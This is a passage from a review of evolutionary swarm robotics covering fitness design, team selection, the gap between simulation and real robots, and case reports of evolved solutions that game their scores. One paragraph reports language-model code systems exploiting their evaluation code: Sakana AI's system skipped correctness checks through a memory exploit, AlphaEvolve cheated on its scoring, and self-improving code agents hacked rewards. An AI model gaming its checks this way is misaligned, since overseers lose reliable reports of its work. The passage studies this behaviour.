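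The short list had a drawback too. One good strategy was for a robot to recharge, move a little way off and wait there almost motionless to save energy. This appeared less often with the short list because, without speed, the list could not distinguish a waiting robot from a roaming one with similar energy.

Gomes and colleagues then combined novelty with fitness in two ways. One was a weighted sum, with 75% of the weight on novelty and both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The other, progressive minimal criteria novelty search, sets a minimum fitness, gives a score of zero to any candidate below it, and scores the rest on novelty alone. In each generation the minimum moves a quarter of the way up to the population's median fitness, and it never falls. For example, if the minimum is 0.04 and the median is 0.20, the next minimum is 0.08.

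Both variants achieved higher fitness than pure novelty search with the longer list, but made little difference with the shorter one. The fitness term apparently helped most when the behaviour measure included quantities that mattered little for survival.

All these comparisons used the fitness function to judge the swarms, even those that had evolved without it. Fitness is a reasonable measure for the charging station, where the score mostly counts survivors. It is less informative for aggregation, where two clusters close together can score nearly as well as one. Fitness also contributed to the results for pure novelty search. The best controller can appear in any generation of that search, so Gomes and colleagues used fitness to identify which one to save.

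The charging-station runs also show why a comparison needs many repetitions. If a third of all runs fail completely, an experimenter who does only three has a 30% chance of seeing no failures. *Investigating an A star Algorithm Based Fitness Function* (2018), for example, compared a score based on a path-planning algorithm with one based only on distance, for robots whose bodies and controllers evolved together. The path-planning score produced fitter robots in most cases, but its performance varied so much that the paper calls the results inconclusive.

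### Selecting robots or selecting teams

In the experiments by Trianni and López-Ibáñez and by Gomes and colleagues, the computer scored a robot or a whole swarm. It could also score each member of a team separately. In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) tested whether the choice between team and individual scoring matters, and how its effect depends on the make-up of the team.

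Waibel and colleagues simulated teams of ten small robots that pushed tokens to one side of an arena 50 centimetres square. In some teams all the robots had the same genome, and in others each robot had a different one. For each kind of team, they selected parents either by individual score or by the team's total. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times on each of three tasks, for 300 generations per run. Then they tested the best team from each run 1,000 times.

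A robot could move a small token alone and got one point for delivering it. A large token took at least two robots to move, and its delivery gave one point to every robot on the team, including those that had not helped.

| Tokens in the arena | Best combination | Result after correcting for unequal conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Six small | Mixed teams, individual selection | Clones did equally well |
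| Four large | Clones, either level of selection | Clones still did best |
| Six small and four large | Clones, either level of selection | Clones still did best |

The corrections in the last column deal with two features that could have distorted the comparison. Each population had 100 teams, so a generation of mixed teams tested 1,000 genomes, while a generation of clones tested 100. With small tokens, the larger number of genomes seems to explain the whole advantage of mixed teams, since that advantage disappeared when Waibel and colleagues gave both kinds of team the same number of genomes and the same number of tests per genome.

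The other feature was the shared credit for large tokens. In the corrected runs, each of the two robots that delivered a large token got five points and the rest got nothing. Mixed teams with individual selection then beat mixed teams with team selection, but still did worse than teams of clones. Waibel and colleagues suggest that a robot in a mixed team has to coordinate with nine different partners, which change every generation, whereas a clone only has to coordinate with copies of itself.

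Among clones, the level of selection made no significant difference on any task, since all teammates pass on the same genome.

Mixed teams with team selection did worst on small tokens, where a weak robot could reproduce because it had strong teammates. They were also among the weakest on the other tasks. However, the computer drew parents from successful teams one by one and put the offspring into new teams, so a good combination of robots broke up after every generation. A method that kept successful teams together might do better.

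The clearest evidence about cause comes from a follow-up experiment with both small and large tokens. Waibel and colleagues evolved mixed teams with individual selection for 300 generations, giving five points to each of the two robots that carried a large token. The teams learned to favour large tokens. Then they switched to giving one point to each of the ten team members and continued evolving the teams. By generation 500, the robots were collecting a larger share of the small tokens than of the large ones, and the team's total score had fallen.

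A large token was worth ten points to the team before and after the switch. Under either rule, a team would have earned 46 points for delivering all the tokens and 6 for delivering only the small ones. The switch changed how a robot's score compared with its teammates' scores. Under the old rule, carrying a large token earned a robot five points that most of the others did not get. Under the new rule, it gave the robot no advantage, while a robot that collected a small token got a point to itself. Selection favoured robots that collected small tokens, even though the average robot ended up with fewer points. Clones do not have this problem, because no genome can gain at the expense of its own copies.

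These results are limited in scope because none of the tasks benefited from specialisation, and Waibel and colleagues did not test teams of partly related robots. They cite biological research suggesting that such teams can combine variety with cooperation.

### One score, several collective behaviours

A fitness function can also leave open whether the robots should cooperate. In *Environment induced emergence of collective behaviour in evolving swarms with limited sensing*, van Diggelen, Luo and colleagues (2022) evolved swarms of 14 simulated robots to find the brightest part of an arena. Each robot could measure the light at its own position, but not the direction in which it got brighter. It could also sense the distance and heading of its nearest neighbour in each of four directions. The controller had no memory, so a robot could not compare the current light level with an earlier one.

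The score was the brightness at the robots' positions, averaged over all robots and the whole ten-minute trial, then divided by the maximum brightness. Robots scored the same whether they got to the bright area by following others or by themselves. Van Diggelen and colleagues ran evolution 30 times in each of three square arenas, with sides of 10, 30 and 45 metres. The best swarms of each run averaged 0.46, 0.39 and 0.33 respectively.

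The researchers needed a separate measure to find out whether the robots cooperated. They calculated how closely each robot's heading matched those of its neighbours, on a scale where 1 means that they all face the same way. With the best controller from each arena, the swarm alternated between scattering and moving together, although the fitness function did not reward alignment. The average brightness tended to rise when the robots were aligned, and to level off or fall when they were not.

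This is good evidence that collective movement can evolve under such a score, but weaker evidence that collective movement caused the high scores. Van Diggelen and colleagues looked closely at only three controllers and did not report evolving a swarm without neighbour sensors. Even a robot without memory could raise its score somewhat on its own by slowing down where the light was bright, because it would then spend more time there. Comparing swarms with and without neighbour sensors would show how much cooperation added to the score.

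The score also left out collisions. They occurred in all three arenas, most often in the smallest, and sometimes made robots tip over or drag one another.

Two years later, *Emergence of specialized Collective Behaviors in Evolving Heterogeneous Swarms* (van Diggelen, De Carlo and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of score with a different set-up. The swarm had 20 robots, ten with one neural network and ten with another. A single genome contained both networks, so evolution selected them as a pair. The researchers did ten runs in the 30-metre arena and examined the best controller.

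Its two halves behaved differently. One half, which the paper colours red, tended to move together and was better at following faint light. The green half aligned less and did better near the centre. The researchers then changed the mix of robots without further evolution and tested each mix 60 times. These are the average scores from two starting points:

| Starting point | All green | Half and half | All red |
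|---|---|---|---|
| 12 metres from the centre, as in evolution | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| At the centre | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Far from the light, the mixed swarm did better than red or green robots alone, but at the centre the green robots did not need the red ones. This suggests a division of labour, although the score contains no term for it.

The comparison does not show that two kinds of robot are better than one. Each network had evolved to work beside the other in equal numbers, so it is not surprising that swarms of only one kind did worse from the usual starting distance. A fairer test would also evolve a swarm of 20 identical robots from scratch. The 2022 swarms can't serve as that control because they had fewer robots and evolved with a different algorithm.

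Separate runs can produce different behaviours even when the set-up is the same. Baldassarre, Nolfi and Parisi (2003), in *Evolving mobile robots able to display collective behaviour*, evolved groups of robots that moved as a single unit. Gomes and colleagues describe the task as gathering and moving towards a light in formation, and report that three classes of behaviour evolved, though each run produced only one. Within a group, robots with identical controllers took on different roles depending on their circumstances. Baldassarre and colleagues needed their own measures of a formation's structure to describe these patterns.

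The e-pucks in Montes-Gonzalez's 2026 experiment also signalled in different ways, or not at all, and scored nearly the same. A designer cannot tell these behaviours apart by score, so one who wants a particular behaviour, perhaps because searchers should stay in contact with one another, has to select for it or check for it afterwards.

### How far the results carry over

When experimenters change only the scoring rule and repeat the run many times, a consistent difference in what evolves must come from the rule. The switch in credit for large tokens is a good example. Comparisons between whole methods are harder to interpret, because replacing fitness with novelty changes the direction of the search, the variety in the population and how the experimenter picks a winner. Such comparisons can show that one method worked better in a given set-up, but not which of these changes was responsible.

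It is much riskier to assume that the function or method that did best in one experiment will also do best elsewhere. Waibel and colleagues got opposite rankings from the same robots in the same arena when they replaced small tokens with large ones. Trianni and López-Ibáñez found that a second objective made little difference when a beacon needed two robots but a large difference when it needed three. If such small changes can alter the ranking, a result from token-pushing robots is a poor basis for choosing the fitness function for a search of a collapsed building.

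These kinds of failure are more likely to recur, because they depend on general features of selection. Robots that can gain on their teammates by neglecting shared work will spread in any mixed population where individual scores decide which robots reproduce. A reward for saving energy can favour inactivity if the robots have not yet evolved a way to recharge. An engineer can check a rescue simulation for these conditions before starting a long run.

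The simulations were also far simpler than a rescue. The controllers evolved in groups of at most 20 robots, mostly in open arenas, and the experimenters could calculate exactly the measure they used to compare results. In a building, rubble would block sensors, robots would break down and nobody would know how many victims there were. These difficulties may change which behaviours evolution can reach, so a fitness function that did well in a simple arena needs to be compared with the alternatives again once the simulation includes them.

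## Case reports: evolved solutions that scored well and missed the intention

The experiments with beacons, charging stations and tokens compared conditions chosen beforehand. Researchers discover many failures of a fitness function outside such planned comparisons, when somebody watches a high-scoring robot and notices that it isn't doing the task. They mostly passed these stories on by word of mouth until Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) collected them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, first posted online in 2018. They sent a call to mailing lists, received about 90 submissions and chose 27 entries, some of which contain several cases. The accounts come from the people who ran the experiments, and Lehman and colleagues checked the facts.

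Most of the entries are about simulated creatures or computer programs, not swarms. But selection acts on them through a score, as it does on swarms, and the loopholes are in the formula, the simulator and the trials, which swarm experiments also have.

### Loopholes in the measure

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that drove their joints. On land, a creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some turned somersaults as they fell, which carried them farther.

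Height raised the score because a taller body moves farther when it falls. If a uniform pole of height h topples without its foot slipping, its centre ends up h/2 to one side, so its average speed over ten seconds is h/20 per second. A pole twice as tall therefore scores twice as much, and it needs no control. Walking requires limbs and signals that work together, and a partly working leg may add nothing to the score. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before the measurement began, so that energy stored in its starting position no longer counted. When Sims made pairs of creatures compete for a cube, some again evolved to be very tall and fell on it. Sims then made taller creatures start farther away.

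Peter Krcah bred creatures for jumping and first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but sometimes it produced a tall tower that stood still. Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground, but this measure also had a loophole. Some creatures scored nearly ten times as much. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and at the start of the trial they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, swinging the foot high into the air.

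The table compares the two measures and a possible third. The tower and the pole have invented heights.

| Creature | Greatest height of centre of gravity | Greatest height of the block that started lowest | Greatest height of whichever part is lowest at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 cm tall | 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| Tower, 60 cm tall | 30 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Pole with a heavy head, 70 cm tall | 60 cm | 70 cm | Close to 0 cm |

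Only the last column ranks the jumper first, because a creature must get its whole body off the ground to score well on it. That is close to what people mean by jumping, although this measure would not protect against a bug in the simulator.

GenProg, a system that repairs faulty computer programs by evolving them, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. In one case, researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. The CPSwarm delivery script has a similar gap, since it ignores boxes that never arrive. In another project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, and evolution produced programs that slept forever. In a third, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a set of target files.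 One candidate deleted the files, after which the scoring code gave every candidate full marks. The researchers eventually got working repairs by rewriting the fitness function or forbidding certain actions.

A formula can also leave out something so obvious to specialists that nobody thinks to write it down. An evolved lens system performed twice as well as two designs that an earlier paper had identified as probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and evolution put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, got another impossible arrangement, and ended the collaboration.

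### Loopholes in the simulator

Sims also evolved swimmers, and here the flaw was in the simulated physics. The simulator advanced in small time steps and used the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. This is accurate enough for slow movements but adds energy to fast ones. For a part that swings to and fro like a weight on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by

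1 + (ω · Δt)²

where Δt is the length of the step and ω is the rate of swinging in radians per second. Suppose the steps last a hundredth of a second. A part that swings once every six seconds gains about 0.01% per step, while one that twitches five times a second gains about 10%. Some of Sims's creatures swam at unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very fast. Others, bred for jumping, knocked two of their own corners together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. After Sims had fixed these bugs, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

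Nick Cheney and colleagues had a related problem with soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, and the steps became so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed the cells out, which added energy that made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Cheney and colleagues increased the damping of ground contact, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

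In the video game NERO, players train simulated robots that evolve during play. Players could put up walls so that the robots would learn to go round them. Instead, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that took them up the walls, which was possible because of a little-known bug in the commercial game engine. Once the developers had blocked this, the robots learned to go round the walls.

*EC surprising us again*, a March 2026 laboratory note from the University of Tsukuba, describes a more recent case. A student was evolving virtual soft robots with a standard genetic algorithm and sent the supervisor a graph of the best fitness in each generation. It started low, rose and levelled off, as it should in a successful run. The supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed that the best robot was using a physics bug to fly away.

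The graph could not have shown this, because a fitness curve has the same shape whether the score comes from walking or from flying. Luckily, the cheat was easy to see, but the supervisor points out that the same thing could happen in an optimisation problem with nothing to watch.

### Regularities in the test

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that learn during their lifetimes. They showed each network a series of objects, some edible and some poisonous, and rewarded or punished it for eating them. Every generation, they changed which objects were edible so that networks could not inherit the answer. The best networks had hardly any connections and used little of their sensor input about the objects.

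The objects had strictly alternated between food and poison, so a network could get nearly everything right by alternating its responses, without identifying a single object. Ellefsen and colleagues solved this problem by putting the objects in random order. A network that merely alternates is then right about half the time, while one that has learnt which objects are poisonous is still right nearly every time.

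Charles Ofria took longer to repair a test of self-copying computer programs. He wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to remove every mutation that made a program copy itself faster. The system paused at each mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then started to rise.

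The test environment always supplied the same inputs. A program that stopped copying when it received those inputs passed the test, whatever it did elsewhere, so such programs survived and spread. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Programs evolved that only sometimes carried out the tasks that sped up copying. A program that carried them out half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and about half of its surviving copies would then run fast. Ofria solved the problem by dropping the separate test and tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment.

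If designers check a swarm's safety with a special trial for collisions, always in the same arena, and discard every controller that fails it, they select for robots that avoid collisions in that trial. The robots may behave differently elsewhere if anything in their sensor readings distinguishes the two situations.

### Cases from groups of robots

Documented cases are much harder to find for robots evolved in groups. Kaiser and Hamann (2024), who work on swarms, warn that evolution may maximise an inaccurately specified fitness function through unwanted behaviour, but this is a general warning, not a report of an actual case. Apart from NERO, only one entry in the collection is about groups of robots.

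In that entry, Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved small two-wheeled robots, each with a blue light it could switch on. The robots scored points for finding food and avoiding poison. Large red lights marked both, and the robots could tell them apart only from close by. Under conditions expected to favour altruism, the robots evolved to light up at the food, which helped others find it. In some other runs, once robots had evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, their competitors evolved to light up at the poison. Some robots lit up at the food but drove behind it, where the others could not see them.

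Lehman and colleagues list these as unexpected but valid solutions. Mitri and colleagues were studying how communication evolves, so a misleading signal was an interesting result. A designer who wanted the whole group to find food would call the same behaviour a failure, caused by scoring robots individually on a group task.

Evolved flocks are a simpler example. Under Reynolds' rules, a standard recipe for flocking, each agent stays close to its neighbours, avoids bumping into them and matches their direction. When the score depended on how well each agent followed the rules, the agents tended to form several small flocks. Ten agents in two groups of five can all follow the rules perfectly, because the rules concern only neighbours. Scoring the whole group at once produced a single flock.

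In *Evolving Neural Network Controllers for a Team of Self-organizing Robots*, Fehérvári and Elmenreich (2010) gave a simulated football team 4,000,000 points for a goal and 20,000 for a kick. They counted only the first ten kicks, to rule out teams that just pass the ball back and forth. This limited the reward for kicking to a twentieth of that for a goal. Without the limit, 200 kicks would have earned as much as a goal. The evidence is indirect, because Fehérvári and Elmenreich do not mention whether they had seen such teams or only foreseen them. Elmenreich later co-wrote the CPSwarm guidelines, which also use football as an example.

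Andre and Teller, in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, used a different safeguard when evolving a team for the 1998 RoboCup tournament. They rewarded players for getting near the ball, for kicking it and for keeping it in the opponents' half, but scaled these rewards so that together they were worth less than one goal. The small rewards could guide teams that had not yet learnt to score, and hardly mattered afterwards. Andre and Teller report no exploits.

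Other swarm failures resemble gaming but have a different cause. In the aggregation runs by Gomes and colleagues, about 40% of the behaviours that fitness-based evolution explored involved no gathering at all. The robots stood still or wandered about, which kept them at least as close together as they had started. Random controllers already reached a best score of about 0.55 on average, so doing very little scored fairly well at first. The formula correctly ranked gathering higher, but the search spent a long time on a poor behaviour before nearly every run learned to gather.

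### Why there are so few swarm cases

Swarms may offer fewer loopholes. Sims, Krcah and Cheney let evolution shape bodies as well as controllers, in simulators that calculated forces and collisions. Most evolved swarms consist of robots with fixed bodies that drive on a flat floor, which leaves fewer strange behaviours for evolution to find. Danesh Tarapore and Laurent Keller, who have both worked on evolved groups of robots, co-wrote the collection, so people in the field knew about the project. If they had known of a swarm as entertaining as the somersaulting pole, the collection would probably include it, although some of the sixty or so submissions left out may have described less colourful swarm cases.

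Researchers also leave such cases out of their papers. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons: many scientists think surprise is too subjective to report, the surprises often have nothing to do with the research question, and papers conventionally present the final successful experiments as if there had been no others. Sims's paper mentions the falling creatures as something to prevent, not as a finding. But leaving cases out can't explain much of the difference between swarms and virtual creatures, because it happens in both fields, and the call for anecdotes was a way to collect unpublished cases.

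The remaining explanation is that people don't notice these failures. A robot that flies away is obvious on video, but a swarm that searches some rooms twice and misses others looks busy, and a viewer would have to track every robot to see the problem. Sometimes nobody has a measure of the intended behaviour. Ward and colleagues describe an attempt by Zaera, Cliff and Bruten to get simulated fish to swim in schools in *Evolving Collective Behavior in an Artificial Ecology*. Reynolds' rules did not capture everything that makes a school, and Zaera and colleagues knew of no work on collective behaviour that measured schooling with a single number. A swarm that exploits a score for such a behaviour might be mistaken for a mediocre success.

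The evidence doesn't show whether it matters more that these cases are rare or that they are hard to notice. The flocking example suggests that some go unnoticed, because a fragmented flock is easy to overlook if the only output is the agents' average score. Designers can guard against this by calculating a second measure that isn't used in selection, such as the number of separate groups.

### How often it happens

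The same pattern has appeared in systems that evolve computer programs with the help of language models. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI presented such a system, which wrote kernels, small programs for graphics processors, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside testers could not reproduce them. Sakana AI then admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases, according to a statement quoted in Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits the discovery to a Twitter user who had examined some of the kernels. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score, has had similar trouble with mathematical problems. *Mathematical exploration and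 discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon", for example when a condition had to hold everywhere but the scoring code checked it only at separate points. A function that must always be positive could then dip below zero between the points. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) adds that, without a smooth and carefully shaped score, AlphaEvolve's search tends either to stagnate or to exploit loopholes.

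Case reports can also show what caused a failure, because a repair is a rough before-and-after experiment. When Ellefsen and colleagues randomised the order of the objects and changed nothing else, the shortcut stopped working, which is good evidence that the original order had made it possible. Some exploits recur when the set-up changes. Krcah built on Sims's work but used a different simulator and score, and both researchers evolved creatures that gained points by toppling over.

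The collection can't show how often these surprises happen, because its call for contributions asked for surprises and nobody knows how many runs took place without one. Lehman and colleagues believe that a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". This compares the mismatch only with other kinds of surprise. They suggest a survey of how often researchers are surprised, which would help, but it would miss mismatches that researchers didn't notice because they never watched the robots.

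A better method is to score every result twice, once with the measure used for optimisation and once with a measure kept aside. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) did this for language-model agents that repeatedly improve code. On KernelBench, a set of tasks in which agents speed up kernels, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the score on the tests the agents could use but not on the tests kept aside. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithmic problems, the figure was 46.8%. The share also grew from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100.

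These figures count every gain that failed to carry over, so they include programs that merely overfitted the visible tests as well as ones that exploited a bug. Because they come from language models editing code, they also cannot be used to estimate how often evolved swarms game their scores. But swarm researchers could use the same method with fairly little effort. For example, they could evolve search controllers on coverage, measure how long each winner takes to find a victim, and count the runs in which coverage rose but search time did not improve.

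### When a surprising solution is a valid one

Some surprises were improvements. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved physical robots with two wheels and two light sensors to drive towards a light. They wondered whether evolution would produce a well-known design in which each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, which turns the robot towards the light. Many of the evolved robots instead spun in lopsided circles that drifted towards the light. These robots still worked at high motor speeds, where the well-known design failed, even though spinning looks inefficient. They also coped better with differences between individual robots and got stuck in corners less often.

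Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved a large collection of gaits for a six-legged robot, so that it could switch gaits if a leg broke. For every combination of how much each foot touched the ground, their algorithm kept the fastest gait it found. Evolution produced a gait in which no foot ever touched the ground, which they had assumed was impossible. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This gait might suit someone who only needs a damaged robot to get home, but it would be useless if the robot had a camera on its back.

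A surprising score can also be correct. Babak Hodjat evolved rules for a multiplexer, a circuit that forwards one chosen input signal, and got a solution with apparently too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected a bug and tested the solution on every possible input. It passed every test because the rules used the order in which the system evaluated them. Such testing is easy for a multiplexer with 11 inputs, which has only 2,048 possible cases, but nobody can test a rescue swarm on every possible building.

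One of the most admired results in the collection seems to depend on an accident of the test, which suggests that such dependence alone doesn't make a solution invalid. In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) evolved simple digital organisms in environments where good decisions required information about past experience. In one task, the organisms earned points for following a trail of nutrients and lost points for stepping off it. They could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best organism to go one step too far. In one population, the organisms evolved a way to count their steps and stopped exactly at the end.

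Lehman and colleagues report that the organism stopped after a fixed number of steps, so it would presumably stop in the wrong place on a trail of another length. The networks that alternated between eating and refusing also relied on a fixed feature of their test. Grabowski and colleagues wanted to know how organisms come to use past experience, and counting steps is one way to use it. But Ellefsen and colleagues wanted networks that learn which objects are poisonous, and the alternating networks learned nothing about the objects.

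Whether a solution is valid therefore depends on the intended task, including conditions that nobody wrote down. Suppose a simulated building contains victims who walk about, and drones evolve to hover beside the exits and detect people on their way out. They may find more victims than drones that search the rooms. This solution is clever if the fire service wants to know who has left the building, but useless if it needs to find workers trapped under rubble. For that task, the simulation should have included victims who cannot move.

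The people who set the task can settle many such cases by watching the robots and deciding whether they would accept the result, but some cases need further tests. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But the circuit depended on peculiarities of that chip and on the temperature in the laboratory. It even got worse when Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit. Its perfect score was measured on the chip used for evolution, so it did not show whether the circuit would work on another one.

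## Tests on physical robots and in conditions not used for selection

Evolved swarms can depend on their simulator, just as Thompson's circuit depended on its chip. Selection keeps any controller that scores well in its trials, so the scores can't show whether the robots are good at searching or have only adapted to the way simulated robots slide along walls. A test not used for selection can show this, because it changes something the controller may depend on.

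A test on physical robots has to stay out of the design process to remain useful. If a designer watches the robots fail, adjusts the simulator and evolves new controllers until some pass, the designer is also selecting for the robot test. Physical tests usually come at the end because robots are too slow for the search. A design process with 200,000 three-minute runs would take a physical swarm more than a year.

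### Neural networks against ready-made modules

Mauro Birattari's group at IRIDIA has compared design methods in this way several times. In *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014) tested two automatic methods on a swarm of 20 e-pucks. EvoStick evolves a neural network that connects the sensors directly to the wheels. Vanilla builds a state machine from twelve hand-written modules. Six are behaviours, such as exploring, stopping or driving towards a light, and six are conditions for switching between them, such as a black floor or a certain number of neighbours. For each task, the two methods used the same fitness function and 200,000 simulation runs each.

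Five researchers who had not worked on either method each invented a task and wrote its fitness function, so nobody could pick tasks that suited Vanilla. The finished controllers then ran ten times per task on the robots. An overhead camera tracked all the robots, and a computer calculated the score from their positions.

| Task | Quantity scored | EvoStick compared with Vanilla on the robots |
|---|---|---|
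| Shelter | Robots inside a three-walled shelter, added up over the run | Significantly worse |
| Covering network | Area covered by the largest connected group at the end | Better |
| Coverage with forbidden areas | Average distance from a point in the arena to the nearest permitted robot at the end | About the same |
| Surface and perimeter | Average distances from points on a white square and on the edge of a black circle to the nearest robot there at the end | Significantly worse |
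| Aggregation | Robots on a black patch, added up over the run | Significantly worse |

Vanilla ranked significantly higher than EvoStick over the five tasks combined. The covering network task was an exception, because Vanilla's performance fell more than EvoStick's in the move from simulation to robots.

Vanilla also used a different search algorithm, which might have explained its success. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2012), in *AutoMoDe*, tested this by training EvoStick's kind of network with Vanilla's search algorithm. The hybrid did no better than EvoStick on either of two tasks, so Vanilla's advantage probably came from its modules.

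The 2014 experiment also tested programs written by five researchers. Each had four hours to program one task freely and another four to program a different task using only Vanilla's modules. They could test their programs in the simulator but not on the robots. The programs built from modules ranked above Vanilla, while the freely written ones and EvoStick ranked below it. Controllers written by people, like evolved ones, can therefore end up working mainly in simulation. However, all five researchers programmed freely on the first day and used the modules on the second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

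In *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015) then used a more powerful search algorithm with the same modules. The new method, Chocolate, beat both Vanilla and the human designers on the robots.

### Nine ways to evolve a network

More powerful search did not do the same for neural networks. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) compared nine methods of evolving them: EvoStick, four versions of NEAT, and four versions in total of two other advanced algorithms. The study also included Chocolate and a random walk, in which robots drive straight until they meet an obstacle and then turn for a random time. A swarm of 20 e-pucks had five missions: gathering on one of two black patches, homing to a single patch, foraging, entering a shelter, and passing through a gate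 in one direction. Each method produced ten controllers per mission, again with 200,000 simulation runs for each.

In simulation, all nine methods did significantly better than the random walk and about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better. On the robots, all nine did significantly worse than Chocolate and only slightly better than the random walk, and the differences among them disappeared. Choosing a method by its simulated score could therefore easily have led to one that barely improved on the random walk.

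The evolved behaviour also changed on physical robots. They bunched together, mostly against the walls. Hasselmann and colleagues think the simulator modelled friction inaccurately, because simulated robots slip past one another and along walls where real ones get stuck. The robots moved in orderly circles in simulation, but the real robots' circles were squashed and irregular, probably because sensors and motors vary slightly between e-pucks. Both problems got worse in crowded places.

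The random walk scored about the same in both settings. Hasselmann and colleagues take this as evidence that the simulator is reasonably faithful and that the evolved networks had overfitted it. That seems right for ordinary driving. But a robot on a random walk turns away from whatever it meets, so it spends little time pressed against walls or neighbours. The random walk therefore hardly tests the simulation of such contact, which seems to have caused the evolved networks' problems.

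### Why flexible controllers might lose more

The group's explanation comes from machine learning, where it is called the bias-variance trade-off. When a model learns from a sample, its expected squared error on new cases is

error = bias² + variance + noise

A model has high bias when it is too rigid to represent the right answer, and high variance when it depends heavily on the sample it learned from. Noise is what no model could predict. A flexible model has low bias, but it can fit chance features of its sample and then do badly on other data.

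Francesca developed the comparison with the reality gap in a doctoral thesis. The simulator takes the place of the sample. A network with freely adjustable weights can fit quirks of the simulated robots that real ones don't share, while a state machine made of a few coarse behaviours has fewer ways to do so. With invented scores, the effect looks like this:

| Controller | Points from behaviour that also works on robots | Points that depend on the simulator | Score in simulation | Score on robots |
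|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 50 | 35 | 85 | 50 |
| Modules | 65 | 10 | 75 | 65 |

The formula doesn't apply literally, because a fitness score is not a squared error, but the general idea fits most of the results. Chocolate lost less performance than the networks, and people did better when they had to use the modules.

Some results fit this explanation less well. Five of the nine methods in 2021 kept a fixed network layout, and two of those included a hidden layer, which gave them about 350 adjustable weights instead of 50, based on the published numbers of neurons. If flexibility alone were the problem, the larger networks should have lost noticeably more performance, but Hasselmann and colleagues found similar performance across all the networks. The covering network in 2014 doesn't fit well either.

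The modules also contain knowledge that the networks had to learn. Every behaviour in Vanilla except stopping already includes obstacle avoidance, which must help because the usual failure is getting stuck on a wall. The modules may therefore transfer well both because there are few of them and because people wrote good ones. Restricting the networks without adding such knowledge would help separate these two explanations. One way to do this is early stopping, which ends the search before the networks fit the simulator too closely. Hasselmann and colleagues consider it promising but not yet reliable.

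### Evolved boats on open water

Evolved networks can also transfer fairly well. Duarte, Costa and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*, built ten boats, each 60 centimetres long and costing about 300 euros, and tested them on sheltered water in Lisbon. Each boat knew its position from GPS and broadcast it to others within about 40 metres. The researchers evolved separate networks for four tasks. They varied the number of boats and the starting positions between trials, and added noise to the simulated sensors, motors and currents.

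| Task | What the fitness function rewarded | Result with eight boats |
|---|---|---|
| Homing | Getting close to a waypoint early and staying close | Much the same as in simulation |
| Dispersion | Keeping the nearest neighbour 20 metres away | Best controller about 2 metres off, the other two considerably worse, against about 1 metre in simulation |
| Clustering | Few separate clusters, with later moments counting more | One controller better than in simulation, one worse, one similar |
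| Monitoring | Share of an area visited recently, with each visit fading over 100 seconds | Better than in simulation |

Every score was also multiplied by a safety factor:

S = 0.1 + 0.9 · min(d, 3) / 3

Here d is the smallest distance in metres between any two boats during the trial. If two boats pass 1.5 metres apart and none come closer, the swarm keeps 55% of its score. The penalty strongly discourages close passes, but it depends only on the closest approach, so a second pass at 1.5 metres does not reduce the score further.

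The three dispersion controllers looked equally good in simulation. All of them held position by circling slowly, but the real boats circled more widely than the simulated ones and drifted out of place. Only the test on the water showed which controller coped best with this. Differences from simulation also need explaining when the real robots score higher, as they did in the monitoring task. Duarte and colleagues attribute those higher scores to some real boats being faster than the simulated ones, which is not evidence of a better controller.

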